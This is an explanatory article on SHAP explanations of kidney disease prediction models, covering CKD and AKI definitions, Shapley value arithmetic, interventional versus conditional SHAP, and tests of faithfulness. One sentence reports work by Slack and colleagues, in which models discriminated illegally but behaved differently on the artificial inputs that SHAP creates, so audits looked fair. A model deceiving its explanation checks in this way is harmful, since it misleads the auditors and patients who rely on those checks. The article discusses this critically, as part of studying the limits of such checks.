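# SHAP and Other Post-Hoc Explanations of Kidney Disease Prediction Models: What Agreement with Medical Knowledge Shows

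## Kidney disease prediction and what an explanation is asked to show

Kidney disease prediction models use a patient's medical records to estimate the chance of a sudden loss of kidney function in hospital, kidney failure years later, or the loss of a transplanted kidney. Many recent ones are machine learning models whose calculations are too complex for anyone to follow, so their developers often publish a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the trained model's predictions produced by a separate method. The most popular method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It gives each input a number, called its attribution, and for any one patient the attributions add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction. Developers then check whether the inputs with the largest attributions are the ones a nephrologist (a kidney specialist) would have picked,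 and they tend to report a match as a point in the model's favour.

### How doctors measure and define kidney disease

The kidneys filter waste out of the blood. Doctors describe how well they do this with the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of plasma the kidneys filter per minute, scaled to a standard body surface area of 1.73 m². Healthy young adults have a rate of around 100 ml/min or slightly more. Measuring it directly is slow and awkward, so laboratories normally estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. Most healthy adults have a blood creatinine level between 0.6 and 1.2 mg/dl (about 53 to 106 µmol/l).

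An equation estimates GFR from creatinine, age and sex, and the result is called eGFR. Under the widely used 2021 CKD-EPI equation, a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dl has an eGFR of about 86. At 1.5 mg/dl it is 53, and at 3.0 it is 23, so the relation is strongly nonlinear. eGFR is only an estimate because muscular people make more creatinine and frail people make less.

The other standard measurement is the urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio (uACR). Albumin is a blood protein that healthy kidneys mostly keep out of the urine, so finding it there points to damage in the kidneys' filters. Dividing by the urine's creatinine concentration corrects for how dilute the sample is.

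Both measurements go into the definition of chronic kidney disease (CKD). The usual one comes from Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), an international organisation that writes guidelines for kidney care. KDIGO's *Clinical Practice Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024) defines CKD as an abnormality of kidney structure or function that lasts at least three months and has implications for health. An eGFR below 60 for that long is enough. So is a uACR of 30 mg/g or more, or lasting damage that shows up on a scan or biopsy. Someone with an eGFR of 75 and no sign of damage does not have CKD. Doctors then grade the disease by eGFR:

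| Category | eGFR (ml/min per 1.73 m²) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 90 or more | Normal or high |
| G2 | 60–89 | Slightly low for a young adult |
| G3a | 45–59 | Slightly to moderately low |
| G3b | 30–44 | Moderately to very low |
| G4 | 15–29 | Very low |
| G5 | Below 15 | Kidney failure |

Albumin is graded separately, as A1 for a uACR below 30 mg/g, A2 for 30 to 300 and A3 for anything higher. Researchers often count the start of dialysis or a transplant as kidney failure, along with an eGFR below 15, as in *Kidney disease progression and all-cause mortality*, a comparison of patients with and without type 2 diabetes.

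The two grades strongly predict kidney failure, and they are the first two predictors a nephrologist would name. In the pooled cohorts that KDIGO cites, people with an eGFR below 30 and a uACR of 300 or more went on to dialysis or a transplant at several hundred times the rate of people with an eGFR of 90 to 104 and a uACR below 10, after adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses.

Doctors already act on such predictions. The Austrian *Consensus paper for the standardized laboratory diagnostics of chronic kidney disease* (2026) relies on an established formula, the Kidney Failure Risk Equation. If the formula puts a patient's five-year risk of kidney failure at 5% or more, the laboratory report should recommend seeing a specialist. If the two-year risk is 40% or more, the report should recommend an immediate visit to a hospital kidney clinic, unless there are signs of an acute and reversible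 problem.

Acute kidney injury (AKI) is the fast version, and common in intensive care. Under the definition of KDIGO (2012), a patient has AKI if any one of three things happens:

- creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours;
- creatinine reaches at least 1.5 times its baseline within 7 days;
- urine output stays below 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight per hour for 6 hours.

A patient whose creatinine rises from 0.8 to 1.1 mg/dl in two days has acute kidney injury, although both values look normal on their own. Merck Manuals' *Staging Criteria for Acute Kidney Injury (KDIGO 2012)* starts severity stage 2 at twice the baseline creatinine, and stage 3 at three times the baseline or at 4.0 mg/dl.

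KDIGO is revising its definition of acute kidney injury. According to its *Acute Kidney Injury* page, a 2026 draft adds biomarkers of structural damage to the definition. In the draft's review form, KDIGO also suggests cystatin C, another blood marker of filtration, when creatinine is less accurate. KDIGO still described the guideline as forthcoming in October 2026, so existing models use older definitions, mostly the one from 2012.

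### What a deep model does with the records

A deep learning model is a neural network with several layers. It takes in a patient's record as a list of numbers, such as laboratory results, blood pressure, age, and a 1 or a 0 for each diagnosis or drug. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The intermediate results are the network's hidden features, and the last layer turns them into a probability, such as a 12% chance of AKI in the next 48 hours. Networks that work over time repeat this for every hour or visit and carry some hidden features forward to the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights, which may number in the thousands or millions, until the predictions come closer to what happened to past patients. Developers don't write in rules about creatinine or other inputs, and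 they can't simply read such rules off the weights after training.

Developers mostly judge a kidney disease prediction model by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so halving every risk would not change it.

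Halving a model's predicted risks would badly harm its calibration, which is the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the outcome. With halved risks, a patient whose true five-year risk of kidney failure is 8% would get a prediction of 4% and would not be referred under a 5% threshold. A common summary is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better.

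A model can do well on both measures for patients like those in its training data and poorly for others. The usual check is external validation, which means testing the model on patients from other places or periods. Explanations are supposed to show which inputs a prediction depends on, which none of these performance measures does.

### Medical coherence as validation

Developers of AKI models publish explanations much more often than they test their models on patients from outside datasets. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, reviewed 47 studies that built models for intensive care. They found some interpretability analysis in 33 studies and external validation in 14. SHAP was the most common method, listed for 17 studies in their table. The count of 33 is generous because it includes plain importance rankings and at least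 one bedside score simple enough to need no separate explanation.

The performance figures are harder to rely on. AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.95 across the studies, and it often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 when researchers tested a model on new patients. In the table, slightly more than half of the studies are listed as having assessed calibration in some way, but Shi and colleagues write that only a few showed a calibration curve or a Brier score.

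The grading gives developers a reason to include an explanation, because a study with a black-box model and no interpretability analysis could lose marks for clinical applicability. That criterion covers whether a study addressed interpretability, but not whether the explanation was accurate.

Across the studies, the leading predictors were creatinine, blood urea nitrogen (another waste product), systolic blood pressure, heart rate and age. Nephrologists would expect these predictors, but creatinine's place among them may partly reflect how AKI was defined, since 42 of the 47 studies used the KDIGO criteria, which are partly based on creatinine.

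Some developers go further and treat the approval as a test the model has passed. Ahmad, Obidallah and colleagues (2026), in *Bioinspired hybrid optimisation and deep belief neural networks*, trained a small deep network to tell whether a patient has CKD. They started with a public dataset of 400 patients and kept 375 after dropping records with too many missing values. A search algorithm chose seven inputs: the specific gravity of the urine (how concentrated it is), hypertension, packed cell volume (the share of blood made up of red cells), sugar in the urine, blood urea, clumps of pus cells and anaemia. In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the same dataset for testing, the network reached an AUROC of 0.996 and a Brier score of 0.022.

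Specific gravity had the largest average SHAP value, and low values of it pushed predictions towards CKD, as expected when kidneys can no longer concentrate urine. Hypertension and a low packed cell volume also pushed predictions towards CKD. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these patterns "are clinically coherent with the pathology and validate the model's reasoning".

The check has some value, because if hypertension had lowered the predicted risk, the researchers would have had good reason to look for a mistake. But they also write that the seven inputs correspond directly to KDIGO's guidelines. The seven include neither creatinine nor albumin, the measurements behind KDIGO's grades, although the dataset contained both. If a list without them counts as agreement, it is hard to think of a list of routine kidney tests that wouldn't. The researchers did not test the model on patients from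 anywhere else, which they name as future work.

### Three questions inside "the explanation makes sense"

When a nephrologist says that a SHAP chart makes sense, they could mean that the chart shows what the model computes, that it fits what nephrologists believe, or that it shows what makes kidneys fail. An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in medicine mostly means how well it agrees with what experts already believe. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. The paper is about language-processing software, but the distinction doesn't depend on language. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many researchers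 fail to separate the two, and they cite the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP as one example.

They argue that the mix-up does harm because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the software made the prediction. A doctor with a risk score is in much the same position.

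Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. If they are right, nephrologists who approve a SHAP chart have judged only its plausibility. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from testing the model, for example by removing the inputs with the highest attributions and seeing whether the prediction changes.

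An explanation can help people make better decisions without showing them how the system works. In one thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, but they would still know nothing about how the system works.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input. For instance, a method might describe a kidney model well for patients with mild disease but badly for those close to dialysis.

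An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model without showing what causes disease in the patient's body. Suppose a hypothetical model warns of AKI on a surgical ward, and its output depends almost entirely on how many creatinine tests staff ordered in the past day. The count predicts AKI fairly well because worried doctors order more tests. For one patient, the model gives a risk of 40%. One explanation method attributes most of this risk to her creatinine, which has risen from 0.8 to 1.0 mg/dl, and none to the test count. A nephrologist would find this explanation convincing, but it is wrong about the model. A better method would rank the test count first, which is faithful to the model but looks medically implausible.

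Gentamicin, an antibiotic she started three days ago, is harming her kidneys, but neither explanation mentions it. Her rising creatinine is a sign of the damage, and cancelling her blood tests would not protect her. An explanation that gave gentamicin as the cause would be plausible and correct about the patient but wrong about the model.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, argue that a faithful explanation will look as sensible or as strange as the model it explains. If the model works in a strange way, a test based on expert agreement will therefore give a faithful explanation a low score for being accurate. An unfaithful explanation of the same model could look like anything, including sound medical reasoning.

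Wang and Wang demonstrate the problem using a simple model that recognises handwritten digits. The model is a weighted sum of pixels, so its true attributions are known. One common test checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a box around the digit, and the model passed every time. Wang and Wang then changed the weights on a single corner pixel so that it had the highest attribution for every digit. The change raised the scores of all ten digits equally, so every classification stayed the same and accuracy remained at 79.51%. The test score fell from 100% to 0%, although the attributions were exactly as faithful as before. Wang and Wang argue that explanations should reveal mismatches with prior knowledge, because these help developers find faults in the model.

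A chart with creatinine and albumin at the top might come from a sound model and an accurate explanation, from a poor model and an inaccurate explanation, or from a study whose design made that result likely whatever the model had learned. Readers of the published paper usually see only the chart and the remark that it agrees with medical knowledge. How far should that agreement raise their confidence in the model?

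## How SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs

The arithmetic behind SHAP comes from game theory. When several players earn a payoff together, what each one adds depends on who has already joined. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats a model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the payoff. Others had done this before, but the paper also showed that six existing explanation methods had the same mathematical form, and its version became the popular one.

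### The Shapley value

The attribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $S$ is any group of $|S|$ inputs that leaves out $i$. The value $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known, so the square bracket is the change in the prediction when $i$ becomes known too. The fraction weights this change by the share of all possible orders in which the inputs in $S$, and no others, become known before $i$. Three inputs can become known in 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and $n$ inputs in $n!$ orders.

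Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of kidney failure from eGFR and uACR. The predicted risk is 0.06 with nothing known, which is the average prediction. It is 0.15 with only eGFR known, 0.12 with only uACR known and 0.31 with both. Two inputs have two possible orders:

| Order | eGFR adds | uACR adds |
|---|---|---|
| eGFR, then uACR | 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09 | 0.31 − 0.15 = 0.16 |
| uACR, then eGFR | 0.31 − 0.12 = 0.19 | 0.12 − 0.06 = 0.06 |
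| Average (SHAP value) | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The two values add up to 0.25, the difference between 0.06 and 0.31. On their own, the inputs add 0.09 and 0.06. The other 0.10 appears only when both are known, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

Shapley's method is the only way of sharing the payoff that has all of these properties:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
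- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every group get the same attribution.
- **Dummy:** an input that adds nothing to any group gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if $v$ is the sum of two other payoff functions, each attribution is the sum of the attributions under those two.

Additivity is harder to justify than the rest. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out that game theorists have called it mathematically convenient, and that it suits models that add up their inputs better than models that combine them in other ways. If a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average 0, SHAP splits every prediction equally between them, whatever their values. For example, a patient with values of 10 and 0.1 gets a prediction of 1, and each input gets an attribution of 0.5.

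Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different list of properties and left out symmetry, which they believed followed from the others. Sundararajan and Najmi showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) that it doesn't. If the inputs always become known in one fixed order, the resulting attributions satisfy Lundberg and Lee's list but differ from the Shapley values. Adding symmetry to the list fixes the proof that only the Shapley values satisfy every property.

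Computing the values takes many calculations, because even 20 inputs form more than a million groups. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, lists the exact calculation as NP-hard in general, which means that no known method stays fast as inputs are added. Models built from decision trees are an exception: in *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found a fast exact algorithm for them and tried it on records of 3,939 CKD patients with 333 inputs. Neural networks usually need approximations.

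Readers can also misread the units of SHAP values. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, are common in this field. Alhaifi, Naemi and Alowidi (2026), for example, used them to detect CKD in *A Risk-Oriented and Explainable Hierarchical AI Framework for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*. As *Interpretable machine learning prediction of all-cause mortality* explains, the SHAP values of such a model add up to log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a risk $p$. An attribution of 0.7 on that scale roughly doubles the odds, which raises a risk of 5% to about 10%, but a risk of 50% to about 67%.

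### What "unknown" means

The four properties do not specify $v$. A trained network needs a number for every input, so it has no output for a patient whose uACR is missing. Some older methods train a separate model for every group of inputs, but this is slow and explains a whole family of models instead of one. SHAP replaces the missing inputs with values from a set of reference patients, called background data.

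To find the prediction with only eGFR known, the software keeps the patient's eGFR, takes a uACR from a reference patient in the background data and runs the model. It repeats this with other reference patients and averages the predictions. When no inputs are known, it takes every value from the background data.

The choice of reference patients can greatly change an explanation. For a model that is a weighted sum, with inputs filled in this way, the attribution of an input is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the reference patients' mean. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.01 for every unit that eGFR falls. A patient with an eGFR of 40 gets an attribution of +0.5 if the reference patients come from the general population and average 90, but 0 if they come from a kidney clinic and average 40. Both attributions are correct because each is relative to a different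 group.

Researchers also disagree about which reference values to borrow. Interventional SHAP takes the missing inputs from any reference patient, regardless of the inputs that are already known. Conditional SHAP, which some papers call observational, respects the correlation between them. If the known eGFR is 20, it uses the uACR values that are typical of people with an eGFR of 20. In symbols,

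$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the patient's own values for the known inputs, $X$ holds the values of a random reference patient, $X_{\bar S}$ is the part of $X$ that fills in the unknown inputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The vertical bar restricts the average to cases that match the patient on the known inputs.

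Conditional SHAP is hard to compute because it needs a second statistical model of how the inputs depend on one another. Looking for matching reference patients instead doesn't work well. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a patient whose value on every input is unique in the data. Once any one input is known, the only match is the patient herself, so whichever input comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over all the orders then gives every input an equal share, regardless of how the model uses them.

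Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally but suggested computing them as if the inputs were independent. Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose algorithm, therefore computes the interventional version, as Kumar and colleagues point out. The algorithm for trees was originally meant to estimate the conditional version, and an interventional option was added later. A paper that reports "SHAP values" without naming the algorithm, its settings and the background data omits much of the information needed to interpret them.

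### Two markers with the same information

The two versions differ most when inputs overlap. For example, two blood markers, A and B, might always be equal, with a mean of 0 across patients and a value of 2 in one patient. A model that ignores B and outputs the value of A predicts 2 for her.

Under interventional SHAP, A gets 2 and B gets 0, because knowing A moves the prediction from 0 to 2 in either order and knowing B never moves it. Under conditional SHAP, knowing B reveals A, so whichever marker becomes known first moves the expected prediction from 0 to 2 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each marker gets 1.

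A different model might average the two markers. It would make the same prediction for every real patient, because A and B are always equal, yet its interventional SHAP values are different:

| Model | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Uses A only | A: 2, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| Averages A and B | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |

Interventional SHAP values differ between the two models, but the difference they reflect has no effect on any patient. Conditional SHAP values are the same for both models and include credit for a marker that one of them never uses.

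Real markers overlap only partly, which makes conditional values harder to interpret. If A and B follow a joint normal distribution with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the model that uses only A gives our patient conditional attributions of 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) works out the case of a model that adds the two markers. With the same correlation, a patient whose A is 2 and whose B is average gets 2.8 for A and −0.8 for B. B's attribution is negative because an A of 2 predicts a B of 1.6, so finding a B of 0 lowers the expected prediction. Interventional SHAP gives simpler values, 2 for A and 0 for B.

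Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, saw the same effect in survey data on 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit. Conditional SHAP gave it some credit because it correlates with inputs the model did use, and gave those inputs less. Chen and colleagues think this can be useful, for example to detect a model that depends on a forbidden characteristic through proxies.

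### Creatinine, urea and eGFR

Kidney models have many such overlaps. Among people of the same age and sex, creatinine and eGFR contain the same information. Urea is a separate measurement, but it also tends to rise when the kidneys filter less.

Suppose the model with eGFR and uACR is restricted to 60-year-old men, and its developers add creatinine as a third input without changing any real patient's prediction. Kumar and colleagues give the general formulas for a duplicated input under conditional SHAP. In a third of the orders, uACR comes first and adds 0.06. In the rest, eGFR or creatinine is already known and uACR adds 0.16, so its attribution rises from 0.11 to about 0.127. eGFR and creatinine now share the credit for filtration and get about 0.062 each, which moves uACR from second place to first.

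The two shares add up to only 0.123, less than the 0.14 that eGFR alone used to get. Treating creatinine and eGFR as a single player from the start would restore the original split. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also recommends attributing predictions to groups of inputs, after proving that standard attributions can fail for very simple functions with just one correlated group. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that exact Shapley explanations don't in general satisfy a consistency requirement for redundant inputs.

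Interventional SHAP has a different problem with these inputs, because it can combine them into patients who cannot exist. For example, it may pair a 60-year-old man's creatinine of 3.0 mg/dl with a reference patient's eGFR of 95, when his own eGFR is about 23. The training data contained no such patients, so the network's output for them may be close to arbitrary, but SHAP still includes it in the average. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that people can exploit this. Slack's team built models that discriminated illegally on realistic data but behaved differently on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations looked fair.

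Chance in training can also change how SHAP ranks the inputs. Two training runs may produce networks that predict almost equally well, with one relying mostly on creatinine and the other on eGFR. An accurate interventional explanation would rank the inputs differently for each network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are collinear (strongly correlated in a linear way), no ranking based on a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its tests of boosted trees, the input that SHAP ranked first was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. According to the paper, SHAP computes each model's Shapley values correctly, but the ranking from one model is a poor guide to the ranking from another.

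A model's inputs can overlap heavily in practice. In *Predicting Donor Kidney Discard Using Machine Learning*, Schliephacke, Schult and colleagues (2026) used data on 4,080 deceased donors in Germany to predict whether doctors would transplant neither kidney. Five of their most influential inputs summarized the same creatinine series: its minimum, maximum, last value, standard deviation and the starting point of a fitted line. The minimum eGFR and two summaries of urea were also among the most influential. Interventional SHAP applied to such inputs can create a donor whose minimum creatinine is higher than the maximum.

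Schliephacke and colleagues report that donor age and markers of kidney function were the most influential inputs across their models, and they take this as a sign that the models are clinically plausible. It is fairly safe to conclude that kidney function as a whole matters to the models, because swapping one creatinine summary for another would not change that conclusion. The evidence would be much weaker for a claim that the minimum creatinine matters more than the last value.

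### From one patient to a chart

A waterfall plot explains a single prediction by starting at the average prediction and adding the SHAP values one by one until it reaches the patient's prediction. For the patient with eGFR and uACR, it would rise by 0.14 from 0.06 to 0.20, then by 0.11 to 0.31. Each bar shows an average over all orders of adding the inputs, so the intermediate totals have no meaning of their own. For example, the 0.20 differs from the prediction with only eGFR known, which was 0.15.

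A beeswarm plot shows many patients at once. Each input has a row, and each patient is a dot in that row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour is the input's value. If the dots for low eGFR lie on the right and those for high eGFR on the left, low eGFR goes with higher predictions. Patients with the same eGFR can still have very different SHAP values for it, because part of each SHAP value comes from combinations with other inputs. Lundberg and colleagues (2019) separate these parts with interaction values. In the running example, these would be 0.09 for eGFR alone, 0.06 for uACR alone and 0.10 for the pair.

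The bar plot is the simplest chart and the easiest for researchers to turn into a list of "top predictors". The length of each bar shows an input's global importance, meaning its average absolute SHAP value over many patients. Taking absolute values removes the direction, so creatinine's bar would look the same whether high creatinine raised or lowered the predicted risk.

Averaging also hides rare effects. If a drug raises the predicted risk by 0.30 in 2 patients out of 100 and has an attribution of 0 in everyone else, its global importance is only 0.006. An input that moves every prediction by 0.01 ranks above it, though no doctor would care about so small a change. Lundberg and colleagues argued for plotting individual patients' attributions for this reason, and in a dataset of 14,407 Americans they found risk factors for death that were rare but had large attributions. A nephrologist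 who approves a bar chart of global importance has seen only how much each input affects predictions on average, and the dangerous mistakes may be in small groups of patients.

### Which version is right?

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness proof supports SHAP much less than people suppose. Shapley's properties concern the payoff function $v$, and there are many ways to derive $v$ from a model. For instance, an input that the model never uses should get 0, but conditional SHAP may give it a nonzero value. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven.

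They propose Baseline Shapley, which replaces the background data with one chosen reference patient. It is the only method that satisfies a longer list of properties that apply to the model itself. A kidney doctor could compare a patient with a healthy person of the same age and sex, so age and sex would get 0. But someone has to choose the reference, and often there is no obvious choice.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version on causal grounds. They distinguish a patient's real characteristic from the number entered into the software. Creatinine and urea rise together in the body for shared reasons, but a person can change one number in the software without changing the other, and the output depends only on the numbers. They argue that explaining what the software does therefore requires averaging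 over the missing inputs without conditioning on the known ones. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut was correct, and attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately make it worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi complain that if a model adds two inputs and both equal 2, the inputs can still get different attributions when their averages differ. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, since the value further from its average did more to move the prediction away from the average prediction.

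Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP a catch-22. Interventional SHAP relies on predictions for patients who could not exist, while conditional SHAP needs a second model and gives results that depend on which inputs are included. They conclude that Shapley values are not a suitable general solution and that researchers should start from a specific question.

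The reply from Chen and colleagues, whose team includes both Lundberg and Lee, is that the right version depends on the purpose. Interventional values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". They support this with two experiments:

- For loans, they trained a model to predict default and then set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.
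- For genes, they took expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

The loan result was almost guaranteed, because an input's interventional attribution in a linear model is exactly the change in the prediction when that input is set to its average. No other ranking could do better at the start. The gene result is more informative, but interventional SHAP did about as well when Chen and colleagues used a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

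Later work has mostly kept this division of labour. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats it and recommends conditional values for highly correlated inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a third version, which requires assumptions about which inputs affect which.

The distinction matters for judging a kidney model such as the hypothetical ward model, which relies on the number of creatinine tests. Patients with more tests tend to have higher creatinine, so conditional SHAP would give creatinine some of the credit, and the chart would make the model look more medical than it is. Interventional SHAP would put the test count first, so it is the better choice for showing what the model uses, at least where the artificial patients are not too unrealistic.

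### What a SHAP value leaves open about the model

People can easily misread a SHAP value even when a model has only one input. Kumar and colleagues give the example $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average prediction is 0 and the prediction at $x=1$ is 2, so the SHAP value there is +2. The curve peaks at $x=1$, so any change in $x$ lowers the prediction, but a reader might take the positive SHAP value to mean that raising $x$ would raise the prediction further.

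Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete, meaning that it has the efficiency property, and linear, meaning that in a model that just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP qualifies. Suppose a user sees an input's attribution for one patient and wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near that patient, such as "the risk rises with uACR" and "the risk falls with uACR". Any rule based on the attributions then satisfies

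$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

where the two terms are the rule's worst-case rates of correctly keeping one description and correctly switching to the other. A coin toss achieves the same.

The proof relies on the background data, because a SHAP value compares the patient with reference patients whose inputs may be very different. Bilodeau and colleagues keep the model's behaviour near the patient fixed and change it elsewhere to give the attribution any value they choose. For example, two models with a single input might both predict 0.30 at a creatinine of 2.0 and average 0.10 over the background data. Both then get a SHAP value of 0.20, even though one model's prediction can be rising at 2.0 while the other's is falling.

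The theorem assumes that some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and for linear models SHAP does reveal the direction of an effect.

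This is a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce models like these. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether SHAP values had indicated which direction would raise the prediction and which inputs the prediction was most sensitive to. SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on the tabular data. None of the datasets came from kidney medicine and the tabular networks were small, so the results are a strong warning for kidney models but don't show how well SHAP works on them.

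SHAP's supporters can fairly answer that the method was designed to divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, not to forecast what happens when an input changes. They can also cite tests by Lundberg and colleagues, in which SHAP's tree algorithm outperformed other explanation methods across 21 measures on the CKD data. But those tests compared methods with one another, so the best one could still be poor at a given task. The same paper reports that Shapley-based explanations matched people's intuitions in 12 simple scenarios, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible.

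Other critics doubt that the division itself makes sense. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which an input that matters to a prediction gets a SHAP value of 0, continuing an argument from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023). For example, suppose a model has two independent yes/no inputs, A and B, each "yes" for half of all patients. If A is "yes", the predicted risk is 0.10 whatever B is. If A is "no", the risk is 0.40 when B is "no" and 0 when B is "yes". For a patient with "yes" on both, A alone guarantees the prediction of 0.10. Yet learning A lowers the expected prediction by 0.05 if B is still unknown and raises it by 0.05 if B is already known, so A's SHAP value, the average of the two, is 0. B gets −0.05, although changing B would not change this patient's prediction. These values are calculated correctly, but a doctor who took the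 0 to mean that A does not matter would be wrong.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first, then testing the model directly by changing its inputs and running it again. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% sensitivity whether a model with ten inputs reacts to a small change, provided that its output cannot change too steeply. That many runs is usually practical for a kidney model. The person running the test would have to recalculate eGFR whenever creatinine changes, or the test would again use patients who could not exist.

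## Attribution for deep models over time, and tests of its faithfulness

The example with eGFR and uACR had two inputs, but a network for hospital patients may take in 50 measurements for each of 24 hours, or 1,200 inputs. These form 2^1,200 groups. No computer can run the network on all of them, so software has to approximate the attributions, and popular approximation methods can give different attributions for the same patient.

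### Four approximations

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP itself, turns the problem into a regression. It runs the network for a random sample of groups, filling in the unknown inputs from the background data, and then fits a simple formula to the results:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of inputs, $z_i$ is 1 if input $i$ keeps the patient's value and 0 if not, and the fitted $\phi_i$ are the attributions. The regression gives each group the weight

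$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of inputs in the group, so groups with almost none or almost all of the inputs count most.

The two-input example shows why this works. The formula must give 0.06 with both inputs off and 0.31 with both on, so the attributions must add up to 0.25. The prediction is 0.15 with only eGFR known and 0.12 with only uACR known, so matching these would take attributions of 0.09 and 0.06, which fall 0.10 short of the required total. The best fit adds half of that shortfall to each input, giving 0.14 for eGFR and 0.11 for uACR, which are the exact Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression always recovers these values if it includes every group. With only a sample of groups, it gives an estimate, and even a rough estimate of 1,200 attributions requires well over a thousand groups.

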